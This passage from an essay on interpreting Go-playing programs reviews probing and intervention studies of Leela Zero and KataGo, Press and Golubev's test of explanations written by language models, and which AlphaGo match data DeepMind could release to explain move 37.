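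A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To show that it does, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, researchers have to alter the internal numbers and see whether the output changes. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* applies this test to how Leela Zero handles ladders, and finds that a very small part of the network controls its judgment of whether a ladder works. The researchers chose ladders because the problem is narrow, and thought a general account of the network was almost certainly out of reach with current techniques. A commenter added that such networks seem to pile "heuristics on top of heuristics" even to count a group's liberties, rather than use one correct method.

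Zhou and colleagues' study of KataGo's value network came closest to the idea of stones working together. They needed about 100 to 250 patterns of stones to reproduce the network's estimate for a single position, even though they varied only ten stones. Professional players recognised some of the patterns but found others confusing. In one position, a group of three stones favoured White, while another group that shared two of those stones favoured Black. The full calculation would be much larger for the position before move 37, because there are about 69 billion ways to choose which of its 36 stones to keep.

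All of these studies left out the search, which mattered a great deal for move 37. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined a program that plays the board game Hex and found that its search discovered concepts before its network had learned to encode them. AlphaGo's search could likewise have found something about P10 that neither of its networks encoded.

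The newest work tests explanations in words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to write simple yes-or-no descriptions of a position, such as whether one side had more stones in danger of capture. A good description should be true after the better move and false after the worse one. It should also be false when a player starts with the better move but later throws the advantage away. This method is very close to the prediction test, though Press and Golubev say it does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the program's own reasoning.

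Each description's score is its accuracy on the group it handles worst of the three. The best Go result was 0.314, up from 0.159 when the same model wrote descriptions without the study's method. Flipping a coin for each position would score about 0.35 on average, so most of these descriptions were still unreliable. In the chess part of the study, titled players preferred the higher-scoring of two explanations only 61% of the time, which suggests that experts' approval is a weak guide to whether an explanation holds up in other positions.

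No published study of this kind seems to have examined move 37 or move 78. Someone could use KataGo to apply Press and Golubev's method to P10 and P7. But the method works best when one move is clearly better, and KataGo rates several moves about as highly as P10.

### What DeepMind could still release

| Data from the match version | What it would help to settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts and average evaluations at move 37 | How much better AlphaGo rated P10 than P7 | Only the approximate prior for P10 |
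| Principal variations at moves 13, 15, 29 and 37 | Whether AlphaGo was preparing P10, and what it expected to follow | Fan's remark that AlphaGo found P10 after move 36 |
| Visit counts and principal variations at move 79 | Whether AlphaGo searched L10 thoroughly before choosing K10 | Hassabis's figure of about 70% |
| Value network outputs for altered positions | Whether distant stones raised its estimate for P10 | Nothing |
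| New searches of altered positions | Whether those stones changed AlphaGo's choice | Nothing |
| Network weights, rollout program and search settings | Would let outsiders run the last two tests themselves | The general design and some of the sizes |

The most useful release for researchers would be the weights, the numbers that a network learns during training. They would not replace the logs, because a new search would not exactly repeat the one from Seoul. But the logs only record what AlphaGo did in the actual position, so researchers could not use them to find out what it would have done with one stone missing.

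DeepMind has allowed this kind of research on a later program. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to look for ideas such as king safety and mobility inside AlphaZero, and examined how well those ideas predicted its evaluations. A similar study of AlphaGo could start with territory and influence.

If DeepMind did not want to publish the weights, it could run the tests itself, provided that it still has a working copy of the match version. Outside players could choose 100 altered positions and publish their forecasts before the tests. The value network could evaluate all the positions in seconds. Searching each position once for one minute would take less than two hours, but each search would need to be repeated a few times because the results vary.

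The log for move 37 may be the easiest to publish, since Silver has already looked up the prior in AlphaGo's records. If the log showed nearly equal averages for P10 and P7, the net explanation would account for a preference AlphaGo barely had.
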